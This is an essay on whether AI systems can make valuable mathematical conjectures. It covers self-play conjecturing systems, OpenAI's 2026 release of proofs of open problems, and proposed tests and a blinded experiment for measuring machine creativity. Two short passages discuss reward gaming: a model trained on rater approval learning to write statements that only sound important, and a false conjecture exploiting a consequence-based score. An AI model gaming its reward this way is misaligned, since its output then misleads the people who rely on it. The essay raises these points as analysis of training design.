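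Because Lean checks proofs automatically, a developer can train a model by having it attempt a million proofs, rewarding the successes and repeating. But a conjecture's value depends on what mathematicians later do with it, and that can take fifty years to become clear, which is too long to wait for a training reward.

Developers could instead reward conjectures that mathematicians like today. But a model trained to please raters might learn to write statements that merely sound important. Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Tao has applied this principle, known as Goodhart's law, to AI in mathematics.

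The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he points out that AI systems improve against objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next word or winning a game. He doesn't see what objective could lead to a new conceptual framework, and asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" He adds that models learn from texts that record ideas only after somebody has put them into words, so the act of imagination is missing from the training data.

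An ability can emerge as a by-product of training for something else, even if developers can't write down a formula for that ability. People invented calculus, for example, though natural selection didn't select for it. But this shows only that a gap could close without a direct reward for guessing well, and by-products are hard to predict.

### Programs that set their own problems

Some systems already learn by making conjectures and trying to prove them. Gabriel Poesia, David Broman, Noah Goodman and Nick Haber described one called Minimo in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). It starts with the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic, and sees no human theorems or proofs. A single neural network writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs:

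1. The network writes a batch of conjectures. The software only lets it choose symbols that keep each statement well formed.
2. The network guides a search for a proof of each conjecture.
3. Minimo grades the proved conjectures by difficulty. If the network had considered the steps of a proof very unlikely, the conjecture counts as hard.
4. Minimo trains the network on the new proofs and on the graded conjectures, then asks it for more hard ones.

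Minimo also learns from failed searches, which usually prove other statements along the way. It trains on those statements as if they had been the targets.

Over several rounds, the conjectures became harder for the original network, and the network got better at proving them. It also got better at proving theorems people had written, although it had never trained on any.

Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma applied the idea to a full-sized language model in *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover, 2025). One copy of the model, the conjecturer, reads a known theorem and writes a related conjecture. Another copy, the prover, makes many attempts to prove it, and Lean checks them. A conjecture that the prover proves every time is too easy to teach it anything, while one that it never proves gives it no proof to learn from and may be false. So the system trains the conjecturer on conjectures that the prover proved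 in only a small share of its attempts. It also steers the conjectures towards the kinds of human-written problem that the prover can't yet solve.

The prover eventually solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of competition-style problems written in Lean. The previous best was 13.2%, from a method that repeatedly trained a model on its own proofs of human-written problems. That method stalls when the remaining problems are too hard, because the model finds hardly any new proofs. Self-made conjectures can provide problems harder than those the prover has already solved but easier than those it can't yet solve.

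This is good evidence that developers can train a model to conjecture at the right difficulty. But neither system gives credit for a conjecture it can't prove, and the Riemann hypothesis has gone unproved for 167 years. The systems train a model to pose good exercises for itself. That skill overlaps with what people admire in Riemann, but it doesn't include judging that a statement is true and important when one is far from being able to prove it.

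### Scoring a conjecture by its consequences

A developer could estimate a conjecture's importance without waiting fifty years by measuring how much it helps with other problems. Suppose a prover can solve 40 of 200 test problems within an hour. If it can solve 65 when allowed to assume the conjecture, the conjecture scores 25.

A false conjecture could get the highest score, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, which could let the prover "solve" all 200 problems. The developer would have to at least penalise conjectures that look false, or else count only those that somebody later proves, which again excludes the hardest ones. A conjecture could also score well by restating several of the test problems at once.

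Gangloff considers a similar loop for new concepts, in which a system proposes a definition and scores it by the theorems that follow from it. He accepts that this might work for judging definitions, but thinks inventing a new type of object is the harder half of the task. He says he will lose his bet against current systems if one of them proposes a new category of object that later proves valuable.

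### What OpenAI's October release tested

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published a result on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

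The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this much thinking costs between $100 and $1,000.

The most celebrated result, which took more than the standard procedure, was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis: the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width, however narrow. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would win an instant Fields Medal. The release solved no Millennium Prize problem (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026), but the proof of the full hypothesis followed within seven weeks.

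All this shows that AI had become extremely good at proving things by October 2026. It is much weaker evidence about conjecturing, because OpenAI gave the model its problems. Mathematicians had formulated those problems, in some cases over a century earlier, and had decided that they mattered. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from the days after the release. The mathematician Nicholas Williams wrote that his colleagues also have to "think about what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Another mathematician, Henry Wilton, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems.

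The release does provide indirect evidence about two related skills. To settle an open problem, a model has to find out whether the statement is true, and 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. But the model may have tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so this is only weak evidence of good judgement. The model also had to find intermediate statements and unexpected connections. Roman Sauer's favourite technique replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of random-looking motion. He found that the model had used it, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. Frey's insight about Fermat's Last Theorem was of a similar kind.

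Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many bad ideas the model tried for each good one. The company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

Fast automated proving may also help machines learn to conjecture, because it provides the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition needs. If a model can settle even 6% of hard open problems in an afternoon, developers can collect thousands of new conjectures with known answers and train models on them. This would help with assessment much more than with selection.

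### What people said AI could not do

Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* (August 2025) proposed an "ultimate test" of creativity, in which AI would have to solve, without human guidance, an open problem that had resisted extensive human effort. Its examples were Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The article said that an AI system asked to prove one of them would only report that no proof exists, but that sceptics would have to concede if a system passed.

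Nine months later, an OpenAI model disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. The company was then testing an unreleased model on open problems, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced ten more results in August 2026. People chose the problem and checked the answer, but they do that in any exam, so AI met the article's general criterion in May 2026. It is less clear that AI has met the criterion for the four famous examples, because Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis.

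Critics now often ask for more than proofs. Klainerman wrote in October that even correct proofs of major conjectures would not show that AI can invent new concepts and theories, which he considers the creative core of mathematics. This is a harder test than the one in Mind Matters, but Klainerman did not propose the earlier test. A sceptic moves the criterion only by promising to be convinced by a proof and then refusing to be. Other people had also drawn the same distinction long before AI could prove much. In 1939, Turing separated intuition from the work of constructing proofs.

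The Mind Matters test was a poor test of conjecturing because it relied on the assumption that nobody could solve such a problem without a conceptual leap. If Gowers is right about how language models work, they can sometimes solve one by drawing on broad knowledge and trying many ideas.

Other judgements went out of date just as fast:

- In Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Geordie Williamson admits that he and many others predicted around 2024 that mathematicians would not get useful answers from language models. In May 2026 he was still preparing slides to persuade mathematicians that the models could sometimes help. By the time he wrote up the lecture, he thought most had already had a useful answer.
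- Before the unit distance result, Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math".
- Gowers observed in August 2026 that nearly all the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved with examples or counterexamples. Two months later, only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, and the most celebrated one was a theorem about every zero of the zeta function.

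Gowers had expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. In May he had already written, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), that everybody was having to revise their assessments upwards, after the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour.

People retell failed predictions of this sort more often than the cautious predictions that came true, because the failures make better stories. Optimists have also been wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, and they were wrong by decades. The recent record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust claims that AI won't do something in mathematics soon. It is weaker evidence that machines will soon make good conjectures, because most of those predictions were about solving problems, where developers had a clear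 reward to train on.

According to Klainerman, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called this prediction irresponsible. Mathematicians could find out fairly soon whether it was right, if they can agree on what would count as fulfilling it.

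### Birch's test

Birch's test sets three conditions for a discovery made by a machine. The discovery must be automatic, meaning that no person steered the program to it. It must be interpretable, so that mathematicians can state it precisely. And it must be non-trivial enough for experts to start working on it.

No result has clearly passed the test. Murmurations fail the first condition. PatternMiner's inequality for Schubert constants comes closer, since an agent found it, but it is too early to say whether it will lead to further research.

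"Automatic" is also a matter of degree, since somebody always chooses the software, the data or the subject. The last condition has also become harder to apply. Conjectures used to inspire research partly because nobody could prove them, but a machine that proves its own conjecture the same day leaves experts much less to do.

### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported this "Einstein Test" in February 2026. To pass, the model would have to reach the theory without anyone suggesting it. As of early December 2026, no model is known to have passed.

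Einstein reached his equivalence principle in 1907 and had published it by 1911. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could learn about the leap that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make from its training data, and would only have to do the later work. A training cutoff at the start of 1907 would test that claim much better.

A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model might fail simply because it had learned to reason badly. A success could be false if a later footnote or a wrongly dated book had slipped into the training data, or if the testers' questions hinted at the answer, for example by asking the model to think about a man falling off a roof.

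Mathematics allows an easier version of the test, which avoids the shortage of old texts. Researchers could take a capable model whose training data ended before a recent discovery, such as the murmurations of 2022, and give it the same tables of elliptic curves that the discoverers had. They would need to run the test on many discoveries, and on some conjectures that turned out to be false, because a model that proposes hundreds of patterns will eventually propose the right one.

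### Gowers's test

Gowers would be convinced by proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem natural and beautiful in hindsight, and which nobody could easily stumble on. His standard is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem.

The problem generalises the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. You can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. With n features there are 3ⁿ cards, and mathematicians wanted to know how many you can lay out without a set. Until 2016, the best upper bound was a little better than 3ⁿ/n. That year, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ in a few pages, building on an idea of Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach. For 1,000 features, this lowered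 the bound from roughly one card in a thousand to roughly one in 10³⁷. Gowers recalls that the method was completely unlike anything he had thought of trying, and that many people rushed to find out what else it could be used for.

OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis partly met this standard. It far surpassed all earlier results, and other papers soon used it. But Leech and colleagues report that the paper's stated contribution was making two existing methods compatible, and they quote one commentator who saw "nothing much" original in it. Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis only as code, so mathematicians will need time to judge whether its ideas seem natural.

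Gowers points out that a surprising idea may already be in the training data. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the mathematical literature. His test also depends on what surprises him. It concerns proofs, but one could adapt it to conjectures by looking for one from a machine that no expert had thought of and that seemed obvious once stated.

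### Gangloff's test

Gangloff expects a new counterexample to be long and useful only for its original purpose, whereas a new concept should be short and help prove results that nobody could prove before. The definition of a group is a good example of such a concept. A machine would pass this test if it introduced a similar definition and people used it. As of early December 2026, there is no clear case of a machine doing so.

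Taken literally, part of this criterion is impossible to meet. A definition is an abbreviation, so any theorem provable with it can also be proved by writing out what it stands for. The proof gets longer, perhaps too long for anyone to find. So the test has to measure how much harder the later results would have been to prove without the concept.

Reuse is also easy to inflate, even unintentionally. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and a system that writes hundreds of papers could cite its own definition in all of them. Only reuse by people or unrelated systems should count. That kind of reuse takes years to appear, and a good concept can go unnoticed for longer. Galois's main paper on equations did not appear until 1846, 14 years after his death.

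### A blinded comparison

All four tests ask whether a machine can produce something outstanding, but none of them would show whether people do it more often. That requires giving people and machines the same task and counting everything they produce. A suitable experiment might work like this:

1. Collect about 200 new research papers from several fields before they become public, so that no model has trained on them and no follow-up work exists.
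2. Give each paper to a specialist who did not write it and to an AI system. Each has a fixed budget of time or money and the same mathematical software, and submits one conjecture, a short reason for it and a probability that it is true.
3. Have an editor rewrite all the conjectures in the same style and remove anything that reveals who made them.
4. Ask other specialists which conjecture in each pair they would rather see settled, and whether either is trivial or already known. Also ask them to guess which came from the machine. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.
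5. Give every conjecture to the same set of provers, with the same budget, and record which ones they prove or refute.
6. Publish the conjectures without saying who made them, and count after two and five years how many other people have used.

If specialists preferred the human conjecture in 60% of pairs, an experiment with 200 pairs would have about an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The one mathematician who compared agents' conjectures for Kambhamettu and colleagues judged only 12 pairs, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

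The experiment would measure generation, assessment and selection separately. The judges' preferences and the later use of the conjectures measure selection. The share that is new, non-trivial and not refuted measures generation. For assessment, one can score each stated probability p by

(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the conjecture turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. Lower is better. Somebody who says 90% scores 0.01 if the conjecture is true and 0.81 if it is false, so overconfidence is costly. This works only for conjectures that the provers settle, which are probably the easier ones.

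Many mathematicians now use AI in their work, so some of the specialists would have to work without it. A third group should work with it, since a person with AI may do better than either alone. The judges might also prefer conjectures like those their field usually produces, which would favour people. The later counts would partly correct for this, but only if nobody revealed who made each conjecture before then.

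A single experiment would measure the gap on only one date. To find out whether the gap lasts, researchers would have to repeat the comparison every year or so with new papers and the newest models. If the human advantage shrank each time, that would support Gowers's expectation that it will soon disappear. If the advantage stayed the same while the models kept getting better at proofs, that would be the best evidence so far that language models lack something that more training doesn't supply.
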